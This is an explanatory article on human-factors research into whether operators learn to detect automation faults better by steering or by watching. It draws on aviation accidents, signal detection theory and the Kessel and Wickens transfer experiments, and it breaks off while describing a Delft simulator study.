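# How human operators learn to detect faults in automated systems: observation versus hands-on experience

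## What does learning to detect a machine's faults involve?

Many people now check the work of machines. A pilot watches an autopilot, a control-room worker watches a plant that regulates itself, and an engineer reviews code that an AI agent wrote. Each of them is an *operator*, a person responsible for a system that a machine partly or wholly runs. A machine that carries out a task by itself is an *automated agent*. The operator has to notice a *fault*, a state in which the machine, or the system it controls, no longer behaves as it should. Psychologists and engineers have studied this skill since the 1960s, often with pilots and laboratory steering tasks. Much of their work bears on whether people learn to tell correct from faulty behaviour better by watching a system run or by direct experience of it.

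China Airlines Flight 006 illustrates most of the elements of the problem. On 19 February 1985 the Boeing 747, with 274 people aboard, was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet northwest of San Francisco when its outer right engine failed to speed up with the other three. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) uses flight recorder data to reconstruct what happened next. With thrust missing on the right, the aeroplane tended to swing and roll that way. The autopilot countered by turning the control wheel to the left, by about 7 degrees at first and about 20 degrees half a minute later, after the engine had died. The wings stayed nearly level until the autopilot reached its limit of 22.9 degrees, and then the aeroplane began to roll right. The captain, who was watching the falling airspeed, switched the autopilot off about a minute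 later, when the right wing was already some 64 degrees down. The aeroplane rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before he regained control. Everyone survived, but two people were seriously injured.

The investigators wrote that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the coming loss of control. *Masking* occurs when corrections, by an autopilot or a person, hide the visible signs of a fault. One sign, the control wheel's slow movement to the left, remained visible. But the captain did not normally include the wheel in his instrument scan, and his hands were not on it.

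### The supervisor's job

The crew of Flight 006 spent most of the night performing supervisory control. The National Research Council's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* defines this as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes in systems that otherwise run automatically. Sheridan's *Automation* divides the job into six functions: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience.

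When something breaks, the operator has to notice the fault (*detection*), find out what it is (*diagnosis*) and put it right (*recovery*). A person can succeed at one and fail at the next. On Flight 006, the flight engineer saw from the gauges almost at once that the engine was not responding, but during the dive he wrongly concluded that the other three engines had also failed, when they were running at or near idle. In trying to recover, the captain ordered a restart at 41,000 feet, although a restart could not be expected to work above 30,000 feet, and he never applied the rudder that would have balanced the uneven thrust. The crew also detected too late that the autopilot was nearing the limit of what it could correct.

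Experiments also show that noticing a fault is separate from identifying it and responding correctly. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) describes a 1968 simulator study in which Vreuls and colleagues made autopilots fail during landing approaches. Pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot went dead, but only 5 of 216 in which it steered slowly off course. Some pilots responded to a failure by naming or disengaging the wrong axis of flight. Researchers would miss those errors if they counted only detections, and could not distinguish them from unnoticed failures if they counted only successful recoveries.

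*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic reason to expect people to be bad at detecting a machine's faults. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including monitoring, which people do badly. Citing laboratory research on vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

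Her second argument is that operators who stop controlling a process by hand lose the fine timing of manual work, and that the knowledge they need for unusual situations "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness". She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on what their supervisors had learned in earlier years of manual control, and that the next generation would not have that knowledge. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) still starts from this argument.

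Bainbridge's argument leaves the question about learning open, because she ran no experiment comparing operators who had learned in different ways. She also granted that manual operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they use for control but may be as poor as anyone else at noticing changes in other variables. So doing the job by hand might teach a person a lot about some faults and nothing about others.

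### What the operator learns, and how

To recognize that something is abnormal, an operator needs some idea of what is normal. Researchers call this the *internal model*, the operator's learned expectation of how the system responds. In *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection*, Wickens and Kessel (1977) describe how an operator might use this model to detect faults. The operator has an expected value for each important variable and a sense of how much it usually varies. The operator compares these expectations with what they see, hear and feel, adds up the differences over time, and reports a fault once the total passes some threshold.

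Detecting a fault depends largely on how much variation the operator expects. Suppose an engine normally takes 8 seconds to respond to the throttle, and today it takes 11. An operator who has learned to expect anything from 4 to 12 seconds has no reason to suspect a fault, but one who expects 7 to 9 seconds does. Both know the correct average, but only the second knows the normal range precisely enough to detect this fault.

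Waiting gives the operator more evidence, but Wickens and Kessel pointed out that if the faulty behaviour goes on long enough, the operator's internal model starts to incorporate it and the fault begins to look normal. They therefore expected accuracy to peak at an intermediate delay.

An operator can build such a model in several ways. *Learning by observation* means learning how a system behaves by watching it run, without influencing it. The crew of Flight 006 had plenty of opportunity for that, having spent almost ten hours watching the automatic systems fly. "Direct experience" is a looser phrase, and it covers three different things:

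- *Manual control* is doing by hand the task the machine would otherwise do. A pilot who switches off the autopilot and flies feels how much wheel and rudder the aeroplane needs.
- *Failure experience* is working with the machine while it fails and meeting the consequences. The captain had never lost an engine in flight, but he had dealt with engine failures or shutdowns on 11 simulator flights during his initial 747 training.
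- *Probing* is giving the machine inputs or questions chosen to reveal how it behaves. The flight engineer did this when he pushed the throttle of the bad engine forward and back and watched the gauges for a reaction.

Steering a system and probing it can happen together. In *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens counted among the advantages of steering that a person can test hunches about the system by feeding signals in, which is probing. So if people who steer a system come to know it better than people who watch it, the cause may be the steering itself or the small experiments it allowed, and the comparison alone can't show which.

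### The role in training and the role at the fault

The investigators of Flight 006 thought that the captain would probably have been more alert to the uneven thrust if he had disconnected the autopilot when the engine trouble began. They may well be right, but their claim is about what he was doing during the fault, not how he should have learned to detect one. His training had included a good deal of hand flying and simulated engine failure, so he had learned partly by controlling the aircraft, but he was monitoring the autopilot when the fault occurred.

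Two questions are easy to run together here. One is which role a person held while learning, and the other is which role the person holds when the fault occurs. Crossing them gives four situations:

| | Watching when the fault occurs | Controlling when the fault occurs |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned by watching** | A recruit who has only ever monitored a plant, and still monitors it | The same recruit, who now has to run the plant by hand |
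| **Learned by controlling** | A former manual operator who now supervises the automatic plant | A manual operator still at the controls |

An experiment that compares the top left cell with the bottom right changes both the training and the role at the fault. If the controllers detect faults better, they may have learned more in training, or they may have had better information when the fault occurred, such as the feel of the stick. To isolate the effect of learning, the experimenter has to vary the training and keep the role at the fault the same. Researchers call the effect of training in one role on later performance in another *transfer*, and they need control groups to measure it.

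Whether manual practice makes better supervisors can be tested by comparing how well three groups detect faults while watching a system. The first group has practised controlling the system, the second has spent the same amount of time watching it, and the third has had no practice. If the first group beats the third, something carried over from practice, though it might be only familiarity with the display and the response button. The second group has that familiarity too, so if the first group also beats the second, controlling taught its members something useful for watching that an equal amount of watching did not. The same method can test transfer from watching to controlling, and the result may differ. Kessel and Wickens based their experiment on this design.

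Using different people in each group also matters. If everyone takes turns steering and watching, they keep the mental model they built while steering when they switch to watching, which reduces the difference between the two kinds of training.

### Scoring a detector

Suppose two observers each watch 100 short episodes of a machine at work, 20 of them faulty and 80 normal. Observer A reports a fault in 16 of the faulty episodes and 8 of the normal ones. Observer B reports a fault in 18 of the faulty episodes and 36 of the normal ones. Which observer is better at detecting faults?

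B catches more of the 20 faults but also reports a fault in nearly half of the episodes where nothing is wrong. A person who reported a fault in every episode would catch all 20, so the number caught is not enough to measure detection skill. Signal detection theory addresses this problem, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains it with the formulas used here. A *hit* is a report of a fault that is there, and a *false alarm* is a report of one that is not. The theory assumes that each episode gives the observer some impression of how wrong things look, and that the observer reports a fault when the impression passes a personal cut-off, the *criterion*. Lowering the criterion increases both hits and false alarms. *Sensitivity* is how well the person tells faulty from normal behaviour, separate from their readiness to report a fault.

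The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average impression in faulty episodes and the average in normal ones, in units of standard deviation:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and about 84% becomes 1. For observer A, d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.10) = 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. For observer B, d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.45) = 1.28 + 0.13, or about 1.4.

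| | Observer A | Observer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, of 20 faulty episodes | 16 (80%) | 18 (90%) |
| False alarms, of 80 normal episodes | 8 (10%) | 36 (45%) |
| d′ | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.93 | 0.84 |

So B catches more faults than A but is worse at telling faults from normal episodes. If A raised false alarms as often as B does, in 45% of normal episodes, then by the same formula A would catch 19 or 20 of the 20 faults. If B raised false alarms as rarely as A does, B would catch only about 11.

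The last row of the table gives another measure of sensitivity, the area under the ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off. The area is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone who never errs. It is also the proportion of the time that someone shown one faulty and one normal episode side by side would pick out the faulty one, which for A is about 93%. The measure d′ assumes that impressions follow a bell curve in both kinds of episode, with the same spread. Under those assumptions, the area equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. When the assumptions fail, d′ shifts with the cut-off, and some researchers then prefer measures of the area that don't rely on them.

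A is not the right choice for every job. A low cut-off is sensible when a false alarm only requires a glance at a gauge but a miss would destroy an aircraft. But instructions can change an operator's cut-off. Stanislaw and Todorov mention radiologists who were told to go through all their images with a low cut-off first, then re-examine the positive ones with a high one. Sensitivity is harder to change, and ideally training would improve it.

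Training can also shift the cut-off unintentionally. Szalma (1997) found that practice with feedback made observers more cautious about reporting signals in some vigilance tasks, and that the caution carried over to other tasks. Cautious observers raise fewer false alarms, so a researcher who counted only false alarms might have mistaken this caution for skill.

Monitoring is continuous, so researchers have to divide it into intervals to score it. Wickens and Kessel counted a response as a hit if it came within six seconds of the fault, and divided the remaining time into six-second intervals in which any response was a false alarm. They also recorded *detection time*, the delay between the start of a fault and the response. Detection time should be interpreted alongside accuracy, because people can usually trade accuracy for speed, or the reverse. The average also leaves out faults that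 a person never noticed, so someone who catches only the obvious ones can look quick.

These scores do not measure whether a person was monitoring the machine. *Complacency* means checking a machine less than its reliability warrants. Relying on an automatic aid can lead to two kinds of error. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not report it, as when a pilot overlooks an engine fire because no warning came on. A *commission error* is following wrong advice from the machine, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false warning.

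*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found that both novices and experts became complacent when other manual tasks competed for their attention, and concluded that simple practice does not cure this. If so, a good internal model is only part of what an operator needs. The captain of Flight 006 had 3,748 hours in the 747, but he was staring at the airspeed indicator and missed the roll shown on the instrument right next to it.

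## Does controlling a system teach people to notice its faults better than watching does?

The best evidence that controlling a system teaches people to notice its faults better than watching does comes from a single experiment with 18 students, which Kessel and Wickens published as *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (1982). Students who had first steered a simulated system by hand were better at noticing its faults when they later watched an autopilot steer it. Students who had spent the same number of days watching did no better than beginners. But the experiment was small, and it tested only one kind of fault, which people who steer are especially well placed to notice.

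### Steering a cursor or watching an autopilot

The students, all right-handed men, saw a target move along a smooth, partly predictable path on a screen. A cursor chased the target while random disturbances pushed the cursor about, much as gusts push an aircraft. In the manual condition, the students steered the cursor with a joystick, and in the monitoring condition they watched a simulated autopilot steer it. In both conditions, they pulled a trigger on the joystick when they noticed that the cursor had begun to respond differently to steering.

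That change in response was the fault. A joystick can govern a cursor in two ways. If it sets the cursor's speed, the cursor stops when the person lets the stick spring back to the centre. If it sets the cursor's acceleration, the cursor keeps moving until the person pushes the other way. Kessel and Wickens mixed the two, in proportions that depended on a number *a*:

response = (1 − a)/s + a/s²

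In control theory notation, 1/s stands for the part of the response in which the stick sets the cursor's speed, and 1/s² for the part in which it sets acceleration. Normally *a* was 0.3, so the stick mostly controlled speed. When a fault occurred, *a* jumped to 0.9.

Suppose someone holds the stick one unit to the right for one second and then lets go. Ignoring the gusts, the cursor is moving at 1 unit per second just before the release, with or without the fault (0.7 + 0.3 normally, 0.1 + 0.9 with the fault). After the release only the acceleration part is left, so the normal cursor slows to 0.3 units per second, while the faulty one continues at 0.9. With the fault, the person steering has to start braking much earlier to avoid overshooting the target. A person watching sees the cursor overshoot more than usual, which gusts can also cause.

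Wickens and Kessel expected steering to produce a more precise internal model, partly because people who steer know what they told the system to do and can compare it with what the system did. Someone watching the autopilot has to guess its commands from the movement of the cursor, which also reflects the disturbances.

The students formed three groups and took part on six consecutive days:

| Group | Days 1–3 | Days 4–6 |
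|---|---|---|
| Steer, then watch | Steered | Watched |
| Watch, then steer | Watched | Steered |
| Watch throughout | Watched | Watched |

Each three-day block had one day of training, then two days of testing. A test day had 15 trials of 150 seconds, each with about five faults, so a student met roughly 150 faults in two days of testing. On ten of the 15 trials, the students also did a second tracking task with the left hand. The computer introduced a fault only when the cursor was close to the target, because otherwise the cursor would sometimes jump and reveal the fault. Pulling the trigger restored the normal response. If the student missed the fault, the computer began to restore the normal response after six seconds.

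On the training day, every student practised with both the normal and the faulty response, then saw demonstrations of the change from one to the other. All three groups therefore learned what the fault was like. Students who steered experienced the fault while controlling the system, and could move the stick to see how it responded. Students who watched saw the same kind of fault but could not influence the system.

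### How Kessel and Wickens scored detection

The experimenters combined accuracy and speed in one score:

score = 10 × (area under the ROC curve) − (detection time in seconds)

A student with an area of 0.90 who took 3.0 seconds on average would score 9.0 − 3.0 = 6.0. Someone who guessed and took 5 seconds would score 0, and someone who detected every fault instantly without a false alarm would score 10.

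The formula treats a second of delay as equal to 0.10 of area. A slower but more accurate student, with an area of 0.95 and an average time of 3.5 seconds, would also score 6.0. Kessel and Wickens acknowledged that the units were somewhat arbitrary. The weighting probably suits an aircraft near the ground better than a chemical process that takes an hour to go wrong. The choice of weighting matters little when one group is both faster and more accurate, but a good deal when the two measures conflict, as they did in an earlier study by the same researchers.

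### What carried over from one role to the other

The experiment allowed five comparisons, and in three of them the people compared had the same role when the fault occurred.

| Comparison | Role at the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering or watching, days 1–3 | Different | Steering better, F(1,10) = 18.4 |
| Steering after watching, or watching after steering, days 4–6 | Different | Steering better, F(1,10) = 6.76 |
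| Watching after steering, or watching for the first time | Both watching | Better after steering, F(1,10) = 5.19 |
| Watching after watching, or watching for the first time | Both watching | No reliable difference |
| Steering after watching, or steering for the first time | Both steering | No reliable difference overall, but better at first after watching |

The statistic F compares the difference between groups with the variation among the people in each group. If there were no real difference between two groups of six, F would exceed 4.96 less than one time in 20.

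The largest result (F = 18.4) compares people who learned by steering and were still steering when the fault occurred with people who learned by watching and were still watching. The steering group was both faster and more accurate, so it was not trading accuracy for speed. But the groups differed in both their training and their role during the fault, so the result may come from steering during the fault rather than from having learned by steering.

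After the groups swapped roles, the people now steering still detected faults better than the people now watching, but by a smaller margin. Three days of steering practice did not make up for only watching when the fault occurred.

The evidence about learning comes from the third row. In that comparison, everyone watched the autopilot with the same information on the screen, but some had steered for three days beforehand and others were new to the experiment. Those who had steered scored higher, so what they had learned with the joystick still helped when it no longer moved the cursor.

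Kessel and Wickens doubted that familiarity with the experiment explained this, because the group that watched throughout was just as familiar with it by the fourth day and still did no better than first-time watchers.

Watching first did little for later steering. Students who had watched first started out much better at steering than students who began with steering, but the difference was gone by the second day of testing. The researchers described the benefit as small and transient. They concluded that people build relatively separate internal models in the two roles, and that only the model built by steering is much use in the other role. A model built by watching lacks the feel of the stick and the person's own way of correcting errors.

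The 1982 article also reports that watchers with manual experience relied on different perceptual cues from watchers without it. Manual practice apparently changed what people looked for on the screen, and did not just make them more alert or quicker to respond.

### The earlier study, in which everyone did both

Wickens and Kessel had already compared steering with watching in 1977, using the same cursor and the same fault, to try to resolve a disagreement between two earlier experiments. In Young's 1969 experiment, people who watched took two to five times as long to notice a change in a system's response as people who controlled it. In 1975, Ephrath found the reverse in simulated landings. Neither experiment tested transfer. Wickens and Kessel's didn't either, because all five participants alternated between steering and watching on the same days.

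The five were student pilots who practised for two days and then spent three days on the test trials, steering in half the trials and watching in the other half. They detected faults considerably faster when steering but somewhat more accurately when watching. Wickens and Kessel described manual detection as "only slightly less accurate".

The loss of accuracy looks larger in the raw figures. With no second task, all five caught a higher share of the faults when watching than when steering. On average they caught 48% when steering and 69% when watching, with false-alarm rates of 12% and 14%. Those averages correspond to a d′ of roughly 1.2 for steering and 1.6 for watching. Some of the speed advantage of steering may therefore have come from responding quickly to the obvious faults and missing the rest.

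Steering still had the higher combined score, because the gain in speed outweighed the loss of accuracy. But its advantage was only about a fifth as large as in the 1978 experiment, where steering was better on both speed and accuracy.

The gap grew, as Wickens and Kessel had predicted in the 1977 report. They expected a larger gap with separate groups because they thought people who had never steered would be worse at noticing faults when they watched.

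The gap did grow, but for a different reason. Performance when watching was virtually identical in the two studies, while performance when steering had improved. Kessel and Wickens therefore suggested a new explanation, that participants who alternated came to depend on the visual cues they used when watching and kept relying on them when steering, at the expense of what they could feel through their hands. Students who only steered would not have formed this habit.

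This explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results, and simpler explanations are possible. The students who steered in 1978 did 15 manual trials on each test day, compared with six in the earlier study, so they may simply have had more practice. The improvement in steering is also less certain than the other results. Kessel and Wickens reported t = 2.18 with 9 degrees of freedom, which passes the usual threshold for statistical significance only in a test that looks for a difference in one direction.

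The match between the two sets of watchers also creates a problem for the transfer result. The five student pilots steered on every day of the earlier study. If steering makes people better watchers, they should have done better at watching than the first-time watchers of 1978, who had never steered, but they didn't. Perhaps people need a solid block of manual practice before it carries over, or perhaps switching back and forth prevents them from using it. It could also be chance, since one study had only five people and the other had six in each group. The two studies together support transfer less strongly than the 1978 experiment does alone.

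### How much the transfer experiment can support

The groups were small. The abstract of the conference report lists 16 students, but its method section and the journal article both list 18, and the statistics fit groups of six. With two groups of that size, an F of 5.19 corresponds to a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, which would be a large effect of training, but the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 2.6. Small experiments that barely reach statistical significance tend to overestimate the effect, so the true benefit is probably smaller than 1.3 standard deviations. Kessel and Wickens reported this statistic only for the trials without a second task, which were a third of the total.

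Small groups make the negative results even harder to interpret. With six people in each group, an ordinary significance test would miss a true difference of one standard deviation about two times in three. The results are therefore weak evidence that earlier watching doesn't help with later watching or steering. This is especially true for steering, where there was a large difference on the first day of testing.

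Results from small samples can be misleading. When Wickens and Kessel first reported the 1977 study at a conference, they had data from three participants, and the advantage of manual control appeared to grow as the second task got harder. The full report, which included five participants, did not show this pattern.

The answer to the familiarity objection depends heavily on the group that watched throughout. Kessel and Wickens found no reliable difference between this group and first-time watchers, but they did find one between the students who had steered and first-time watchers. They reported no statistic for the most important comparison, which is between the two groups who were watching on days 4 to 6. A significant result for one group and a non-significant result for the other don't show that the two groups differ from each other.

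The flat result is also puzzling. First-time watchers improved from one day of testing to the next, so they were learning something from watching, yet the watch-throughout group showed no such gain when it began its second block. One possible explanation is boredom. By the sixth day those students had spent almost a week looking at the same cursor, whereas the students who had steered were doing something new. Extra pay for good detection may have helped to keep everyone's attention, but boredom could still have cancelled a real gain from practice.

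Even if the transfer is real, the experiment doesn't identify which part of the hands-on experience caused it. Manual control, failure experience and probing could each have given the students a better internal model. An experimenter could begin to separate them by having one group steer a system that never fails and another inject test movements while the autopilot steers, but Kessel and Wickens did neither. They also had no group that steered in both blocks, so they could not say how much of the benefit of manual practice remains after the switch to watching.

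The choice of fault in this experiment favoured steering, because the fault lay in how the cursor responded to the joystick, which a person has to learn in order to steer. The result gives some reason to think that a pilot who has flown by hand would be quicker to notice that the controls are responding sluggishly to the autopilot, but no particular reason to think the pilot would be quicker to notice falling oil pressure or a wrong entry in the flight computer.

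The students also knew what the fault looked like, expected another within a minute or so, and received feedback on their detection after each trial. A control room supervisor may wait months for a fault and has usually never seen the one that arrives. Under those conditions, failing to look may matter more than failing to recognize the fault, and an experiment with a fault every 30 seconds can't show whether manual practice helps people keep looking. It also can't show how long the benefit lasts, because the students switched from steering to watching after only one night.

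Even so, nothing in the experiment suggests that people learn better by watching, and the transfer result is what we would expect if steering gives people a more precise idea of how a system responds. I would treat the experiment as moderate evidence for the narrow claim that a few days of manual practice probably help people notice faults that change how a system responds to control, if they watch the system soon afterwards.

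### Has anyone repeated it?

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication, even though the result bears on the training of pilots and plant operators. Some later studies of drone operator training address a related question.

The same laboratory then used the cursor task to study other problems. In *The Application of Additive Factors Methodology to Workload Assessment*, Micalizzi and Wickens (1980) had people watch the autopilot for faults while doing a reaction-time task, to find out which mental resources monitoring uses. They repeated the laboratory's conclusion that people detect faults better when they are in control, but they did not test transfer. In *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems*, a thesis written with Wickens's guidance, Micalizzi (1981) called the experiments on controllers and monitors inconclusive. In 2019, Gawron still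 described this research as sparse and contradictory.

Most of that disagreement concerns the person's role at the moment of the fault. For example, in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025) had 20 professional pilots fly a simulated twin-engine aircraft both by hand and on autopilot while an engine gradually lost power or ice built up. The pilots noticed the engine failure after about 20 seconds in either case. They noticed the ice after an average of 70 seconds when flying by hand and 78 seconds on autopilot, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058).

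These pilots had all learned to fly by hand long before the experiment. The results are a reason not to assume that the large manual advantage found in 1978 holds in a cockpit, but the experiment did not test the value of the pilots' manual training. *Predicting Human Detection of Changes in Controlled Element Dynamics in Manual Control* (2025) is similarly limited because it covers only people who are steering. It models how they notice a change in the system's response from the gap between what they expect and what they see, an explanation close to Wickens and Kessel's.

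Recent work has assumed that manual experience helps a supervisor. In *Embodied Supervision*, Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024) asked ten people to judge which of three moving targets another person was following with a cursor. They were right 88% of the time when they rested a hand on a joystick that moved with the other person's, and 85% when they could only see it move. The researchers conjectured that feeling the commands helped because participants could relate them to their own experience of steering. But all ten had practised steering before the test, so the study had no comparison group without that experience.

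## Why does being in control sometimes help and sometimes hinder detection?

An operator who is at the controls when a fault begins has information that a watcher lacks. But the operator also has more work to do and may correct the fault without noticing it. In the cursor experiments at the University of Illinois, people noticed a changed response sooner when they were steering than when they were watching an autopilot. In simulated landings from the same decade, professional pilots missed faults only on the axis they were controlling by hand. These experiments measured performance at the moment of the fault, not learning.

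### What the person at the controls has to go on

Someone who watches an autopilot steer a cursor gets information only from the screen. Wickens and Kessel argued that someone who steers also gets information from *proprioception*, the body's sense of where the hand is, how fast it is moving and how hard it is pushing, and from how the cursor responds to the hand.

When a fault occurred, people who were steering could feel themselves moving the joystick faster to rein in the cursor, although the stick itself did not push back. In Wickens and Kessel's recordings, the average speed of the stick rose after a fault and before people typically responded. In both roles, the size of the tracking error was the best single predictor of how soon a person responded. For people who were steering, adding stick speed as a predictor raised the correlation with response time from 0.31 to 0.47, which is still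 modest.

Steering gave people only a brief advantage. The share of faults they had detected rose steeply for the first second or two, then much more slowly. When they watched, the share rose more evenly, and later it rose faster than when they steered. Wickens and Kessel suggested that people quickly forget how normal steering feels, and that by then their corrections have also reduced the error on the screen. This would explain why the five participants detected faults faster when steering but caught fewer of them.

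Those five alternated between the roles, so Wickens and Kessel thought the difference in speed came mostly from the extra information at the moment of the fault and little from a steadier internal model.

### How corrections hide a fault

Correcting a fault removes some of the evidence for it. Suppose a fault pushes an aircraft steadily off course by an amount *d*, and whoever is flying corrects in proportion to the error on the display, with strength *K*. The display then settles at

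remaining error = d / (1 + K)

and the controls supply the rest, K × d / (1 + K). If *d* is 10 units and nobody corrects, the display shows all 10. With a *K* of 1 it shows 5, and with a *K* of 9 it shows only 1, while the controls are holding off the other 9. The better the flying, the smaller the visible error.

Evidence of the fault remains, but it is now in the position of the controls. A pilot flying by hand can feel it there. A pilot monitoring an autopilot can notice it only by looking at or touching the cockpit controls, and only if the autopilot moves them.

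Operators in control have evidence of a fault in their own hand movements, but they may not notice it. After a successful correction, the display looks normal and only the hand movements have changed. Wickens and Kessel cited experiments in which people relied on vision over bodily sense when the two conflicted. They also cited McDonnell, who studied sudden changes in steering tasks in the 1960s and observed anecdotally that some people adapted successfully to a change without detecting it.

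Masking may also have exaggerated the disadvantage of watching in Young's 1969 experiment. Young's watchers saw the display of another person who was steering. When that person adapted to the change, the error on the screen shrank, and the watchers had no stick from which they could feel the adaptation. The autopilots in the Illinois experiments and in Ephrath's 1975 landings did not adapt, so their watchers saw more of the fault.

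The crew of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in January 2021, apparently misread controls that showed what the autopilot was doing. *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology (van den Eijkel, 2023), gives this account of the crash. The Boeing 737 was climbing out of Jakarta in a right turn when the left thrust lever began to move back while the right one stayed at climb power. The autopilot turned the control column to the right against the uneven thrust but could not hold the turn, and the aeroplane rolled slowly to the left. The crew did not notice until a "bank angle" warning came on. By then the column was fully over to the right, and the crew took this to mean the aeroplane was banking too far right. The pilot flying rolled it further left, into a dive that killed everyone on board.

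Designers and regulators know about masking. Certification guidance for smaller aeroplanes warns that an autopilot may hide the "tactile cues" that handling has changed in icing conditions, and advises pilots to consider not using it when they can see any ice on the aircraft. Van den Eijkel objected that neither the guidance nor the operating manuals explained what those cues are, or how to monitor the aircraft if the autopilot stays on.

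Masking also makes it harder to decide when to switch the autopilot off. Switching it off early is a way of probing, because the pilot then feels whatever the autopilot was counteracting. If the pilot waits, the autopilot may already be near its limit, as it was on Flight 006, and switching it off can cause a sudden upset. Van den Eijkel and colleagues warn that a pilot startled by this may respond wrongly.

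Even without masking, pilots can take a long time to respond to a gradual fault. Gawron describes a 1997 simulator study by Beringer and Harris in which 24 pilots faced several kinds of autopilot malfunction. When the aircraft rolled at 12 to 15 degrees per second, they responded within 5 seconds. When its nose drifted at 0.2 degrees per second, some took more than a minute. An autopilot that partly corrects an abrupt fault may make it look gradual to the person watching.

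### Testing the feel of the stick

If the advantage of steering comes from what the hand feels, reducing the stick's resistance should reduce that advantage. Kessel and Wickens tested this in a second experiment in 1978, which Gawron summarizes. People did the tracking task with a joystick that offered either 520 grams of resistance or none. The researchers expected detection to be worse with the free-moving stick, but it was not.

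This is evidence against the idea that people detect the fault from the force they are exerting. It is weaker evidence against proprioception in general, because people can still sense the position and speed of their hand on a free-moving stick. They also know what they were trying to make the cursor do. Perhaps they detect the fault by comparing that intention with the result on the screen, in which case the stick's resistance would hardly matter.

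One way to test these explanations is to let people feel the commands without issuing them. Gilbert and colleagues did something like this in their joystick study and found only a small benefit. The benefit was much larger for the pilots in the Delft experiment, who could rest their hands on a moving control column.

### What a second task takes away

Flying by hand is more work than watching an autopilot. The extra work may leave less attention for noticing faults, depending on what else the operator has to do.

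The Illinois researchers first added a second tracking task, in which people used a finger of the left hand to keep an unstable cursor centred. In the 1977 study, this made detection slower and less accurate by about the same amount whether people were steering or watching. Making the second task harder worsened people's steering but had little further effect on detection. In the 1978 experiment, Kessel and Wickens found that the second task hurt people who were steering somewhat more than those who were watching.

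Wickens and Kessel then compared two kinds of second task in an experiment published in 1980. According to Gawron, mental arithmetic made people who were watching worse at detecting faults, but a second tracking task did not. For people who were steering, the second tracking task impaired detection instead. The people steering still detected faults faster and more accurately overall.

One proposed explanation is that watching and steering draw on different mental resources. Someone watching detects a fault by seeing and thinking, which arithmetic interferes with. Someone steering detects it partly through their own responses, which a second manual task interferes with. If this is right, automation may only shift an operator's work from steering to seeing and thinking, rather than reduce it.

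The explanation is plausible, but the pattern is less consistent across the three studies than in the last one alone, because the second tracking task did impair the watchers' fault detection in the 1977 study.

Micalizzi and Wickens tested part of this explanation with their reaction-time task, which people did sometimes alone and sometimes while monitoring the autopilot. They made the task harder in two ways, by obscuring the symbol people had to identify and by requiring a more complicated response. If monitoring uses the same resources as seeing, an obscured symbol should slow people more when they are also monitoring. For instance, it might add 50 milliseconds to the reaction time when they do the task alone and 90 when they are also monitoring. If the resources are separate, it should add the same amount in both cases.

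Obscuring the symbol slowed people more when they were also monitoring, but the more complicated response slowed them by the same amount whether or not they were monitoring. Watching an autopilot therefore seems to compete with other visual tasks much more than with manual ones. Supervisors whose hands are idle may have less capacity for monitoring than they appear to if they also have to read other displays or plan a route.

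### Pilots who missed faults on the axis they were flying

The strongest evidence that control can hinder detection comes from *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings* (Ephrath and Curry, 1977). Fifteen professional pilots made simulated landings with no view of the ground. Either the autopilot flew the whole approach, or the pilot flew the lateral axis (left and right), the longitudinal axis (up and down), or both. The wind ranged from calm to a 10-knot tailwind with gusts to 30, and a fault occurred on one axis, the other or neither.

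Pilots detected faults significantly faster on an axis the autopilot was flying than on one they were flying themselves. According to Gawron, they missed faults only on axes they were flying by hand.

The pilot's role, more than workload, explains why pilots missed faults on the axis they were flying. Ephrath and Curry found that workload was lowest when the pilot only monitored and highest when the pilot was actively flying, but when they separated the effects of workload and role, role had the dominant effect. (Gawron's review reports the workload result backwards, with workload rising as more of the flying was automated.)

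Whether being in control helps probably depends on the kind of fault. Wickens and Kessel pointed out that the fault in Ephrath's 1975 experiment was a gradual sideways displacement of the aircraft. A pilot can correct a displacement by steering in the usual way, and so feels little sign of anything unusual. When the cursor system changed its response, people had to steer differently, and they could feel that change.

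The pilots' own corrections may have made the drift harder to detect. A pilot on a gusty approach corrects constantly, and a drift that requires slightly more correction in one direction is easy to mistake for the effect of the wind. The watcher doesn't have this problem if the autopilot leaves the drift visible on the display. This is a guess, because the published summary doesn't establish how much each pilot corrected, but it fits the finding that role mattered more than workload.

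### Engine failure and ice

The Delft experiment is useful because the same 20 pilots met the same two problems in both roles, and because van den Eijkel and colleagues asked them what they had noticed first. The pilots flew a simulated Piper Seneca, a light propeller aircraft, in a motion simulator. The researchers told them the purpose was to judge the simulator's realism, and mixed in four other flights to make the problems harder to recognize. The pilots talked aloud as if to a co-pilot, and the researchers timed the first remark that something was wrong.

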